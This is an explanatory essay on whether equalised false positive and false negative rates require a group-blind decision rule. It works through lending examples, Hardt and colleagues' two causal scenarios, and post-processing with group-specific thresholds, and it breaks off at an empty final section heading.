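# Equalised false positive and false negative rates, and whether they require a group-blind decision rule

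## What equalised odds asks for, and what "group-blind" can mean

Equalised odds is a fairness criterion for rules that make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, admit a student or hold a defendant in jail until trial. Any such rule turns down some people who would have done well and accepts some who do badly. Equalised odds requires each kind of mistake to be equally common in every protected group, meaning a group defined by race, sex or another category that discrimination law covers. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed the criterion for supervised learning, in which a computer program learns from past cases to predict the outcomes of new ones.

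An older idea of fairness than equal error rates is that the decision-maker should not know a person's group. Legislatures have taken up both ideas. In 2019 Idaho considered a bill to make pretrial risk tools have equal error rates across groups, but it never passed, as Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues recount in the 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. A law California passed in 2022 now requires prosecutors to make their initial charging decision from police reports with mentions of race blacked out. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) examine this reform in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*. We need exact definitions of both ideas to test whether they are equivalent, or whether only a rule that ignores the group can equalise error rates.

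### Two error rates and three criteria

In this invented example, a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups. A is an applicant's group, Y is whether they would repay (1) or default (0), and Ŷ ("Y-hat") is the lender's decision, made before Y is known, to approve (1) or refuse (0) the loan.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 72 | 36 |
| Would repay, refused | 8 | 4 |
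| Would default, approved | 5 | 15 |
| Would default, refused | 15 | 45 |
| False negative rate | 8 of 80 = 10% | 4 of 40 = 10% |
| False positive rate | 5 of 20 = 25% | 15 of 60 = 25% |

The false negative rate is the share of people with a positive outcome whom the rule marks negative. In the lending example, these are good borrowers whom the lender refuses. The false negative rate of 10 per cent is a share of good borrowers, not of all applicants or of all refusals. The true positive rate is one minus the false negative rate, or 90 per cent in both groups. The false positive rate is the share of people with a negative outcome whom the rule marks positive, which in this example means defaulters who get a loan.

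This lender satisfies equalised odds, because both rates match. As a formula, for any two groups a and b:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

Setting y to 1 equates the true positive rates, and setting it to 0 equates the false positive rates. Hardt and colleagues express both conditions as the requirement that Ŷ and A are independent conditional on Y. Once you know whether someone would repay, knowing their group doesn't help you predict whether the lender approved them. Equalised odds still allows the groups to have different approval rates when their base rates differ. The base rate, the share of a group whose true outcome is positive, is 80 per cent in group 1 and 40 per cent in group 2, and the lender approves 77 people from group 1 and 51 from group 2.

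Two weaker criteria each keep half of the formula. Equal opportunity, which comes from the same 2016 paper, equates only the true positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b).

The thought behind it is that people who pay back their loans should have had an equal chance of getting one, whatever happens to those who default. Predictive equality, a term in Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, equates only the false positive rates:

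P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b).

If the lender refused 12 of the 40 good borrowers in group 2 instead of 4, the group's false negative rate would rise to 30 per cent. The lender's decisions would still satisfy predictive equality, but they would violate equal opportunity and therefore equalised odds.

The "positive" outcome can be good or bad, depending on the setting. In lending it is repayment, so a good borrower whom the lender refuses is a false negative. In pretrial detention, researchers usually count a new violent crime as the positive outcome and detention as the positive decision, so a defendant who is jailed but would have harmed nobody is a false positive. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan call this switch a frequent source of confusion. For example, the 2018 version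 of Corbett-Davies and Goel's *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* describes equal opportunity as equal false positive rates, while the original definition uses true positive rates. The descriptions differ because the paper uses 1 to stand for a loan denied or a defendant detained. Predictive equality in a courtroom therefore protects the same sort of person as equal opportunity at a bank, someone who would do no harm or would repay the loan.

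Most lenders decide in two steps. A program gives each applicant a score, and the rule then approves everyone who scores above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both the true positive rate and the false positive rate, and plotting these pairs of rates across all thresholds gives the score's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. Each group has its own curve. A lender may apply one threshold to everyone or group-specific thresholds to the same score.

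Calibration within groups is a fairness criterion for scores. It requires that, among people with the same score, the same share has the positive outcome in every group. Equalised odds instead compares decisions among people with the same outcome, and the two criteria generally conflict when base rates differ. The repayment rates in the table suggest this conflict, since 94 per cent of the people approved in group 1 repay, but only 71 per cent of those approved in group 2.

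### Why not ignore the group, or approve equal shares?

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds as an alternative to two simpler proposals. One is "fairness through unawareness", which means leaving the protected attribute out. They call it ineffective because of redundant encodings, which are other features that, singly or together, let a program predict the removed attribute. Such a feature is called a proxy. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of visits to Pinterest, which in the United States had a small correlation with being female. One such feature reveals little about someone's sex, but a program can combine the many in a browsing history into a good guess. If the protected attribute helped prediction, a program trained without it will tend to reconstruct it from the remaining features and learn essentially the same rule.

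Hardt and colleagues argue that equalised odds also changes a lender's incentives. A lender who ignores race may still classify a small group badly, and has little reason to spend money on doing better because the harm falls on good borrowers in that group. Under equalised odds, the lender can be no more accurate for any group than it can be for the worst-predicted one, so it also loses from predicting that group badly.

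The other rival is demographic parity, which requires the rule to select an equal share of each group. They see two flaws in it. First, a lender could choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other and still pass, as long as the percentages matched. (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan add that the carelessly chosen people then perform worse, which gives their group a bad track record.) Second, demographic parity rules out perfect prediction whenever base rates differ. A lender with perfect foresight who approved 80 people from group 1 and 40 from group 2 would fail the test. Equalised odds always allows the perfect predictor, and the careless lender would fail it because their error rates would be higher in the neglected group.

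The argument against unawareness shows that leaving the group out is not enough for fairness, but not that a fair rule has to use the group. A rule could in principle ignore the group and still have equal error rates.

### Four meanings of "group-blind"

Writers use "blind" for at least four different conditions. The simplest is that the rule does not take the group as an input when it decides, so two applicants who differ only in group get the same decision. If x stands for all the other features and d for the rule, then d(x, a) = d(x, b) for every x and every pair of groups a and b. The designer can still use group data while building the rule. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, study such methods, which they call disparate learning processes. These use each person's group during training to even out results,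 but the finished rule does not use it. "Attribute-blind" has the same sense in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026), where the classifier decides on the other features alone but the fairness penalty in training still depends on the group.

A stricter condition excludes group membership from training as well. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) defines fairness through unawareness this way. A designer who follows this condition cannot directly steer towards equal error rates across groups, because computing those rates requires group data.

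Sometimes "blind" means only that everyone faces one threshold. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues describe a single cut-off on risk as one important kind of equality, in which "all individuals are held to the same standard, irrespective of race". Hardt and colleagues call a single threshold "protected attribute blind", although in their definition the score itself can depend on the group. For example, women in many places reoffend less often than men with similar records, and Corbett-Davies and Goel report that Wisconsin uses risk tools that differ by gender. A judge there who applied one cut-off to everybody would hold men and women to the same standard of risk while still using gender to assess that risk.

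The most demanding condition is that no feature acts as a proxy for the group. It appeals because neutral-looking features have been used to discriminate, as when some American states used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting until the 1960s. But Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that nearly every feature in common use correlates with group membership to some extent, and that some strongly correlated features, such as education in hiring, are legitimate.

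California's charging law shows how much difference there can be between removing explicit mentions of race and removing every proxy for it. Prosecutors' offices must remove explicit mentions of race, people's names and descriptions of skin colour from police reports. Walia and colleagues built a tool for this, which offices used on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. Using 1,445 police reports, they then measured how well a statistical model could separate White from non-White arrestees within a county, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is a perfect ranking. The model scored 0.821 on the complete reports, 0.702 after the removals the state requires, and 0.627 after their tool also removed locations and further physical details. It scored 0.529 on basic facts that a prosecutor has to know anyway, such as the alleged offence. Walia and colleagues would deliberately leave in some cues, such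 as a victim's own words in dialect, because the prosecutor needs the facts of the case unaltered. Removing a fixed list of details can therefore ensure that race is not an explicit input, but proxies can remain to varying degrees, and measuring how much they reveal requires knowing people's race.

From here on, a group-blind rule is one that does not use group membership as an input when it makes a decision. A group-aware rule does use it, in the score, the threshold or both. If the other features X determine the group A exactly, so that A = g(X) for some function g, then any group-aware rule f(X, A) can be rewritten as f(X, g(X)), which is group-blind by this definition but decides every case the same way as the original. Lipton and colleagues grant that such complete encoding is unlikely, but partial encoding is common.

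### Results on one side, inputs on the other

Equalised odds is a property of a rule's results, whereas group-blindness is a property of its inputs. We can tell whether equalised odds holds from the eight counts in the lender's table, without knowing whether the lender used a credit score, the applicants' race or a random draw. Hardt and colleagues call criteria of this type oblivious because they depend only on the joint distribution of outcome, group and decision, that is, on how often each combination of the three occurs. To check whether a rule is group-blind, we can change the entry for group in an applicant's file and see whether the decision changes, which doesn't require knowing whether anyone repays.

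Neither property implies the other, but a rule can have both. A lender who approves everyone is group-blind and has a false negative rate of zero and a false positive rate of 100 per cent in every group, though such a rule is useless.

A perfect predictor makes no errors, so its error rates are equal across groups whether or not it uses group membership. Suppose a disease is present exactly when a blood marker exceeds 10 in men and 12 in women. A test that uses the correct threshold for each sex is always right, so it satisfies equalised odds. A test that ignores sex and uses a threshold of 10 for everyone has unequal error rates, because it gives false positives to women with readings between 10 and 12 but to no men. If the disease began at the same reading in both sexes, a group-blind test could also be perfect.

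In practice, the most common combination is a group-blind rule with unequal error rates. Suppose a lender has little data on group 2, so its score is less accurate there. If it applies one threshold to everyone, it might approve 90 per cent of good borrowers and 10 per cent of defaulters in group 1, but 70 and 30 per cent in group 2. Both error rates are then three times as high in group 2, even though the lender never looked at anyone's group. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that a single threshold generally produces different error rates when the distribution of risk differs between groups, however good the estimates are.

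### How "independent" comes to sound like "blind"

Equalised odds requires the decision to be independent of the group given the outcome, which is easily misread as requiring that the decision not use the group. Zhou, Mareček and Shorten (2025) make this mistake in *Online Learning with Multiple Fairness Regularizers via Graph-Structured Feedback*. They write that equalised odds and counterfactual fairness (roughly, that a decision would stay the same had the person belonged to another group) "both require the predictor to be unrelated to protected attributes", and they describe both as refined versions of unawareness. Both claims are wrong for equalised odds. A predictor that is unrelated to the group, without conditioning on the outcome, satisfies demographic parity, which equalised odds does not require and the lender in the table violates. Unawareness restricts the predictor's inputs,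 and equalised odds places no condition on them.

Statistical independence is a fact about frequencies, and a rule can achieve it by using the group. Suppose that on an entrance test, members of group 2 score five points lower than members of group 1 who would do equally well on the course. A group-blind cut-off at 60 then produces different error rates for the two groups. Adding five points to every group 2 score before applying the cut-off uses the group to make the decision independent of it, given the outcome.

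Equalised odds does prohibit substituting the group for evidence about the person. Hardt and colleagues write that their criterion "allows Ŷ to depend on A but only through the target variable Y", and that it prohibits abusing the group as a proxy for the outcome. A lender who approved all of group 1 and refused all of group 2 would be right about 140 of the 200 applicants in the table, but would violate equalised odds because every good borrower in group 2 would be refused a loan and every defaulter in group 1 would get one. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) is closer to correct in saying that a classifier may use the protected attribute "to the extent that it is meaningful", though strictly the criterion permits any use that leaves both error rates equal across the groups. Technical work now treats group-aware and group-blind rules side by side. For example, *Finite-Sample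 and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) contains one formula for equal opportunity under group-aware rules and another under group-blind ones.

Three questions remain for actual lenders, courts and employers. The first is whether a rule with equal error rates must be group-blind. The blood test shows that in principle it need not be, but real predictors are never perfect, so we would also like an example of an imperfect rule that has equal error rates without being group-blind. The second is whether a group-blind rule can have equal error rates. Approving everyone shows that it can, but we still need to know whether a useful blind rule can too. The third is whether the best rule with equal error rates, meaning the one whose mistakes do the least harm, is group-blind. Definitions alone can't settle this, because the answer depends on how the group, the other features and the outcome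 are related in the population.

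## Two causal stories with identical data: in one the best rule ignores the group, in the other it must use it

Hardt and colleagues constructed two imaginary populations, Scenario I and Scenario II, in which outcomes, groups and scores follow the same distribution, so nobody could tell from those data alone which population they came from. Yet the best rule with equal error rates ignores the group in Scenario I and has to use it in Scenario II.

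Both scenarios can describe a lender whose applicants are split equally between group A = +1 and group A = −1. The outcome Y is +1 for applicants who would repay and −1 for those who would default. N(m, 1) is the normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation 1.

### Scenario I: a financial record that reflects the outcome

In Scenario I the group affects the chance of repaying:

P(Y = y | A = a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2ay)).

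The base rate is therefore 88.1 per cent in group +1 and 11.9 per cent in group −1, an extreme gap that makes the effects easy to see. Each applicant also has a financial record, X2, which is the outcome plus random noise:

X2 = Y + N(0, 1).

People who would repay have an average record of +1 and people who would default have an average record of −1, whatever their group, so the record depends on the group only through the outcome. A future repayment can't cause a past record, so it helps to think of Y as a settled trait, such as being a careful borrower, that affects both. Another feature, X1, reveals the group but gives no further information about repayment. Hardt and colleagues suggest the language spoken at home or a great-great-grandfather's profession as examples, and in their numerical example X1 equals A.

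A lender who cares only about accuracy should combine the record with the group. Before the lender sees the record, the odds that a member of group a will repay are e^(2a) to 1. A record of x2 is e^(2·x2) times as likely to come from someone who would repay as from someone who would default. Multiplying the two gives odds of e^(2(a + x2)), so the most accurate score is

R* = A + X2.

This score adds a point for everyone in group +1 and subtracts a point for everyone in group −1, which Hardt and colleagues liken to "profiling". Banning A as an input would not help, because the lender could add X1 instead.

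The alternative is to score people on their record alone, R̃ = X2. This score satisfies equalised odds because the record is independent of the group once we know the outcome.

### Scenario II: wealth that determines the outcome

In Scenario II the group affects an applicant's wealth, X3, and wealth alone determines the chance of repaying:

P(Y = 1 | X3 = x3) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2·x3)).

People with the same wealth are equally likely to repay, whichever group they belong to, but group +1 is richer on average. Within group a, wealth follows a mixture of two bell curves, N(a + 1, 1) with weight 1 / (1 + e^(−2a)) and N(a − 1, 1) with the remaining weight. In group +1, 88.1 per cent of applicants come from a curve centred on 2 and the rest from one centred on 0. In group −1, 11.9 per cent come from a curve centred on 0 and the rest from one centred on −2.

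Here the most accurate score is wealth, R* = X3. It is group-blind and doesn't look discriminatory, but it violates equalised odds. The best score that satisfies equalised odds is R̃ = X3 − A, which subtracts one point from the score of everyone in the richer group and adds one point to the score of everyone in the poorer group.

| Score | Scenario I | Scenario II |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate, R* | A + X2, uses the group | X3, ignores the group |
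| Most accurate with equalised odds, R̃ | X2, ignores the group | X3 − A, uses the group |

### Why the data are the same

We can show that the two populations match by building up the joint distribution one piece at a time. In both scenarios, half the applicants belong to each group.

In Scenario I, R* is a + Y + noise, so in group a it follows N(a + 1, 1) for people who would repay and N(a − 1, 1) for people who would default. Its overall distribution in the group is a mixture of these two curves, weighted by the group's repayment and default rates. Hardt and colleagues chose the same mixture for wealth in Scenario II.

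The last quantity to compare is the chance of repaying, given the score and the group. In Scenario I the odds are e^(2(a + x2)), which equals e^(2R*). In Scenario II the repayment formula gives odds of e^(2·x3), which also equals e^(2R*). So the outcome, the group and R* have the same joint distribution in both scenarios. This remains true when R̃ is included, because R̃ equals R* − A in both.

### The error rates

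Suppose the lender approves everyone with R* above 0. In Scenario I, a member of group +1 then needs a record above −1. Defaulters' records centre on −1, so half of them get a loan. Good borrowers' records centre on +1, two standard deviations above the cut-off, so only 2.3 per cent of them are refused. In group −1 the cut-off is +1, and the two error rates are swapped. If the lender instead approves everyone with R̃ above 0, the cut-off lies one standard deviation from both averages in both groups.

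| | R* > 0, group +1 | R* > 0, group −1 | R̃ > 0, group +1 | R̃ > 0, group −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 50% | 2.3% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| False negative rate | 2.3% | 50% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Share approved | 92.0% | 8.0% | 76.0% | 24.0% |
| Accuracy | 92.0% | 92.0% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Equalising the error rates lowers this lender's accuracy by eight percentage points. A lender who approved everyone in group +1 and nobody else would be right 88.1 per cent of the time, more often than under the best rule with equalised odds. But the lender also refuses far fewer of the good borrowers in group −1, about one in six under R̃ compared with half under R*.

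These numbers hold in both scenarios, but the lender applies the rule R̃ > 0 differently in each. In Scenario I it approves everyone whose record is above 0, regardless of group. This rule is group-blind and has equal error rates, and it is also useful, since it approves 84 per cent of good borrowers and only 16 per cent of defaulters. In Scenario II the lender has to set a wealth cut-off of +1 for group +1 and −1 for group −1. (In general the cut-off is t + A. Hardt and colleagues print t − A, which has the wrong sign.) This is the imperfect rule we were looking for, because it has equal error rates but is not group-blind.

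Group-specific cut-offs are enough here because R* has what Hardt and colleagues call matching ROC curves. Both groups have the same curve of true and false positive rates, but a given cut-off produces different rates in each group. Setting the cut-offs two points apart makes the rates equal.

Two applicants show how much the causal story matters. In Scenario II, the rule R̃ > 0 refuses someone in group +1 with wealth of 0.9 and an 86 per cent chance of repaying, but approves someone in group −1 with wealth of −0.9 and a 14 per cent chance. The rule seems to favour group −1 heavily. In Scenario I, applicants with the same groups, scores and chances of repaying have financial records of −0.1 and +0.1, so the lender has simply preferred the better record.

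In both scenarios, the cut-off on the chance of repaying is 88.1 per cent for group +1 and 11.9 per cent for group −1. This fits a general result in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) that the most accurate rules under constraints of this kind are group-specific thresholds on the chance of a positive outcome. The Scenario I rule is therefore blind only in the sense that it doesn't take the group as an input, since it still requires a much higher chance of repaying from group +1 than from group −1.

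### No useful blind rule exists in Scenario II

Could another rule equalise the error rates in Scenario II without using the group? Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, point out that a rule automatically satisfies equalised odds if it uses only features independent of the group given the outcome, like the record in Scenario I. With other features, they consider the criterion restrictive for rules with no randomness, because the set of applicants the rule approves must fit the distributions exactly.

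Wealth in Scenario II is one of those other features. Its distribution depends on both group and outcome:

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Group +1 | N(2, 1) | N(0, 1) |
| Group −1 | N(0, 1) | N(−2, 1) |

The good borrowers in group −1 have exactly the same distribution of wealth as the defaulters in group +1. A rule that sees only wealth can't separate them, so it must approve the same share of each. Call that share p. It is the true positive rate in group −1 and the false positive rate in group +1. Equalised odds then forces the true positive rate in group +1 to be p and the false positive rate in group −1 to be p as well. Good borrowers and defaulters are now equally likely to get a loan, so the lender might as well draw lots. The argument covers every rule based on wealth alone, however complicated, including rules that toss coins. (A blind rule with several features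 may have more room, but here wealth is all the lender has.)

Equal opportunity, which equates only the true positive rates, is slightly less restrictive. A blind rule's false positive rate in group +1 must still equal its true positive rate, but its false positive rate in group −1 can be lower. For instance, a lender could approve everyone with wealth between −0.5 and 2.5. It would then approve 68.5 per cent of good borrowers in both groups, 68.5 per cent of defaulters in group +1 and 6.7 per cent of defaulters in group −1. This rule helps distinguish good borrowers from defaulters in group −1 but not in group +1, and it rejects the richest applicants, who are the most likely to repay.

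The total collapse under equalised odds depends on the numbers that Hardt and colleagues chose. If group membership moved R* by half a point instead of one, with base rates of 73.1 and 26.9 per cent to match, the four means in the table would be 1.5 and −0.5 for group +1, and 0.5 and −1.5 for group −1. These all differ, so the argument above no longer applies.

A single cut-off would still fail, because good borrowers in group +1 are wealthier on average than those in group −1, so more of them would clear it. A group-blind rule can equalise both error rates and remain informative only if it sometimes prefers a poorer applicant to a richer one. The most accurate such rule approves people whose wealth is either between 0 and about 2.03 or below −2.03. Its true positive rate is 63.4 per cent and its false positive rate 36.6 per cent in both groups. No lender would want a rule that refuses the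 richest applicants and approves the poorest. Cut-offs of +0.5 for group +1 and −0.5 for group −1 would do far better, with the familiar rates of 84.1 and 15.9 per cent.

*Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* studies this in a more general setting. A group-blind rule does worse there because of errors in predicting the group, which it can't see. If the fairness requirement is too strict, the rule may lose any "meaningful predictive performance".

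### Equal error rates alone do not force blindness in Scenario I

The opposite conclusion about Scenario I, that a rule with equal error rates has to be blind there, is doubtful. Hardt and colleagues do write in their proof that a score satisfying equalised odds "cannot depend" on X1, the feature that gives away the group. They reason that the record is already independent of the group given the outcome, so any use of the group would bring a dependence back.

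A lender can treat two groups quite differently and still have the same error rates for both. Suppose it applies a record cut-off of −1 to a random half of group +1 and a cut-off of +1 to the other half. In group −1, it applies a cut-off of 0 to a random 70 per cent of applicants and tosses a coin for each of the rest. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 73.9 per cent and a false positive rate of 26.1 per cent.

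Such rules are easy to find because equalised odds asks for so little. Let d(x, a) be the probability that the lender approves someone in group a with record x, and let φ be the density of the standard bell curve. The two rates in group a are

true positive rate = ∫ d(x, a) φ(x − 1) dx,

false positive rate = ∫ d(x, a) φ(x + 1) dx.

Each rate is a weighted average of the approval probabilities, so it is linear in d. Requiring equal rates therefore puts two linear conditions on d, which can take a different value at every x, so many functions satisfy them.

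But the lender in this example is wasting information. A cut-off of 0 for everyone would have given both groups a higher true positive rate and a lower false positive rate. Hardt and colleagues' claim is correct if we limit it to rules on the ROC frontier, meaning those with the highest possible true positive rate for their false positive rate.

The reason is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. Under this lemma, the best rule for a given false positive rate approves the people whose evidence most favours repayment. In Scenario I the likelihood ratio is φ(x − 1) / φ(x + 1) = e^(2x), which rises with the record, so the best rule is a cut-off on the record. The version of the lemma that Zeng and colleagues use also implies that, if ties at the cut-off have probability zero, any equally good rule makes the same decisions except for a set of people with probability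 zero. Both groups have the same frontier because their records have the same distribution given the outcome, so two groups at the same point on it must face the same cut-off.

If both kinds of mistake are costly to a lender, it will always choose a point on the frontier. So in Scenario I the best rule with equal error rates is group-blind, but this conclusion requires both equal error rates and optimality.

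### Telling the stories apart takes causal knowledge

An auditor who knows only each person's group, outcome and R* score can establish that R* violates equalised odds, but not whether it is a measure of wealth or a financial record with a point added for belonging to group +1. Any test that uses only these three variables must return the same result for R* in both scenarios. The same is true of R̃, which is an ordinary financial record in one scenario and a wealth score with a correction for group in the other.

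Seeing the features as well hardly helps the auditor. Hardt and colleagues point out that one dataset can contain X1, X2 and X3, with X3 = X1 + X2, and fit both causal stories. The auditor would have to know what the columns mean and how they were produced, for example whether X3 comes from bank statements or somebody computed it by adding X1 and X2.

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla, Hardt and colleagues (2017) turned this into a formal result in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*. They call a variable "resolving" if the group influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A score shows unresolved discrimination if the group affects it along some causal path that no resolving variable blocks. If we accept wealth as resolving, R* is free of unresolved discrimination in Scenario II, because the group affects it only through wealth. In Scenario I the group affects R* directly,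 so R* shows unresolved discrimination. They use the two scenarios to prove that no criterion based only on the joint distribution of group, outcome, features and score can determine in general whether a score shows unresolved discrimination, even for the most accurate score.

One objection is that the two scenarios match only by coincidence. Wealth causing repayment doesn't in itself make X3 − A independent of the group given the outcome. It is independent here only because Hardt and colleagues chose the distribution of wealth to fit. Researchers who infer causes from data often assume that such coincidences don't occur. Under this assumption, called faithfulness, an analyst could tell the two stories apart. Kilbertus and colleagues answer that violations of faithfulness arise naturally when people design predictors. This seems right, since a designer who subtracts A from a score is trying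 to cancel a dependence. The problem also remains with less tidy numbers, because any joint distribution of group, score and outcome could come from a process in which the outcome precedes the score or one in which the score precedes the outcome, provided the group can affect both.

Knowing the causal story can help us choose a criterion. *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (2022) deals with settings like Scenario I, in which the outcome produces the features. In these settings, equalised odds is nearly equivalent to risk invariance, which roughly means that a predictor performs equally well if the link between group and outcome changes. Suppose the base rate in Scenario I moved to 50 per cent in both groups. The accuracy of the rule R* > 0 would drop from 92.0 to 73.9 per cent, because the rule would still add and subtract points for a difference in base rates that no longer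 existed. The accuracy of the rule R̃ > 0 would stay at 84.1 per cent. A lender in Scenario I therefore has a practical reason to want equalised odds, apart from fairness.

That argument doesn't apply to Scenario II, where the relationship between wealth and repayment stays the same even if the groups' wealth changes. A single cut-off on wealth would therefore remain the most accurate rule, while the one-point correction would generally stop equalising the error rates. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) generalises the idea that the right group criterion depends on the causal structure. Counterfactual fairness coincides with equalised odds under some structures and with calibration under others.

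### "Predictive affirmative action"

Hardt and colleagues accept that in Scenario II equalised odds amounts to a form of affirmative action, which they call "predictive affirmative action". They defend it by arguing that R* is in a sense more biased than the outcome. In their example, group has a correlation of 0.83 with R* and 0.76 with the outcome. A lender using R* also exaggerates the gap between the groups, approving 92 per cent of one and 8 per cent of the other when their repayment rates are 88 and 12 per cent.

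The exaggeration comes from the lender's uncertainty, which is easiest to see in Scenario I. When the record is noisy, the lender uses group membership to estimate what the record leaves out. If the noise had a standard deviation of one half instead of one, the most accurate score would add or subtract only a quarter of a point for group membership. With no noise, it would add nothing. Equalised odds moves this "burden of uncertainty", as Hardt and colleagues call it, from the protected group to the lender.

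The defence is weaker for Scenario II as Hardt and colleagues describe it. Once the lender knows an applicant's wealth there, knowing their group doesn't help predict repayment, so a lender who uses R* isn't judging anyone by their group. The correction also brings approval rates to 76 and 24 per cent, a gap well below the real gap in repayment. Someone who thinks wealth is a fair basis for lending could reasonably call that an overcorrection, and whether a lender may lawfully make it is a separate question. Hardt and colleagues advise against treating a violation of equalised odds as proof of unfairness, or its satisfaction as proof of fairness. They recommend using the criterion to find and measure possible problems, which people who know the domain should then investigate.

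## Credit scores: how group-specific thresholds and randomisation equalise error rates

In Scenario II the lender could equalise its error rates with two cut-offs, because the score had the same ROC curve in both groups. Most real scores predict better for some groups than for others, and then cut-offs alone are usually not enough. Hardt and colleagues proposed a more general method, post-processing, in which the lender keeps its existing predictor and changes some of its decisions afterwards, partly at random. They tried the method on American credit scores. It is still a standard tool, and *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), for example, uses it to equalise error rates before turning to the remaining conflicts with other criteria.

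### Correcting a yes-or-no prediction

Suppose a bank has bought a program that predicts only "will repay" or "will default". The bank can't retrain the program, but it knows from past customers how often the program is wrong. In group 0 the false positive rate is 0.2 and the true positive rate is 0.8. In group 1 they are 0.1 and 0.6. Half of the applicants in each group would repay.

Hardt and colleagues call a rule "derived" if it uses only the program's prediction, the applicant's group and possibly a random draw. The bank chooses two probabilities for each group: p₁, the chance of approving someone the program would approve, and p₀, the chance of approving someone it would refuse. If the program's original rates in the group are F (false positives) and T (true positives), the new rates are

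new false positive rate = p₁F + p₀(1 − F),

new true positive rate = p₁T + p₀(1 − T).

We can plot each pair of rates as a point, with false positives on the horizontal axis and true positives on the vertical axis. Following the program puts a group at (F, T), and doing the opposite puts it at (1 − F, 1 − T). Refusing everyone gives (0, 0) and approving everyone gives (1, 1). By choosing approval probabilities between 0 and 1, the bank can reach any point in the quadrilateral with these four corners, but no point outside it.

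Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so that point must lie in both quadrilaterals. The bank makes fewer mistakes the further up and to the left the point is. Group 0's upper edge starts with the line from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0.8), where the true positive rate is four times the false positive rate. Group 1's upper edge ends with the line from (0.1, 0.6) to (1, 1). These lines cross at (0.15625, 0.625), which is the best common point if both kinds of mistake cost the same.

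In general, the bank can find the common point with the lowest expected cost by solving a linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints. The unknowns are the four probabilities. The expected cost of mistakes is linear in them, and so are the constraints that each lies between 0 and 1 and that the two groups' rates match. Standard software solves such problems almost instantly.

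In this example, the bank keeps a random 78.125 per cent of group 0's approvals and refuses the rest. In group 1 it keeps every approval and also approves a random 6.25 per cent of the people the program would refuse. With 3,200 applicants in each group, the results are:

| | Group 0, before | Group 0, after | Group 1, before | Group 1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers approved, of 1,600 | 1,280 | 1,000 | 960 | 1,000 |
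| Defaulters approved, of 1,600 | 320 | 250 | 160 | 250 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 62.5% | 60% | 62.5% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 15.6% | 10% | 15.6% |
| All mistakes | 20% | 26.6% | 25% | 26.6% |

The bank now classifies both groups less accurately. In group 0, 350 people lose their loans, and 280 of them would have repaid. In group 1, 130 people gain a loan, but 90 of them will default.

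The result also depends on how much the bank loses from a default compared with refusing a good borrower. At the common point, the bank approves four good borrowers for every defaulter. If a default costs more than four times as much as refusing a good borrower, the cheapest rule with equal error rates is to refuse everyone. If it costs less than six times as much, the bank could still lend profitably without the equal-error requirement to the people the program approves in group 1, because six of them repay for every one who defaults.

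If the bank ignored group membership, it would have to use the same p₁ and p₀ for everybody. The gap between the groups' false positive rates would then be (p₁ − p₀) × (0.2 − 0.1), which is zero only if p₁ equals p₀. In that case the bank approves everyone with the same probability, whatever the program predicts. So to equalise the error rates, a bank that has only this yes-or-no prediction must either use group membership or ignore the prediction.

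### Correcting a score

A lender that can see the underlying score can equalise error rates at a much lower level. In Scenario I, the most accurate yes-or-no decisions have a false positive rate of 50 per cent in one group and 2.3 per cent in the other. If the lender corrects those decisions with the method above, the false positive and false negative rates are both 33.8 per cent in each group. If it works from the score instead, both are 15.9 per cent. The lender can use the score to tell which applicants are close to the threshold, so it can move the threshold instead of reversing decisions without knowing which were close.

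With a score, each group has an ROC curve instead of a single point. A lender who chooses at random between two thresholds refuses everyone below the lower one, approves everyone above the upper one, and approves people in between at random. This lets the lender also reach the points on the straight line joining the thresholds' two points on the curve. The region it can reach is the convex hull of the curve, down to the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where decisions are no better than chance.

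Equal opportunity requires only that the groups have the same true positive rate. A continuous ROC curve includes every true positive rate, so the lender can achieve this with one threshold per group and doesn't need to randomise.

Equalised odds also requires all groups to have the same false positive rate, which is the horizontal position on the ROC curve. At each false positive rate, the highest true positive rate that all groups can reach is that of the group with the lowest curve. This group needs only one threshold, provided its curve is concave. A group with a higher curve has to move down to the same point, which a threshold rule can do only by randomising.

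The lender does not need the lottery if the groups' curves match, as in Scenario II, or if they cross at a point the lender is happy to use. But the crossing point may give a poor trade-off between false positives and false negatives. With more than two groups, the curves are very unlikely to all cross at one point (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024, *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*).

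### When correcting afterwards is good enough

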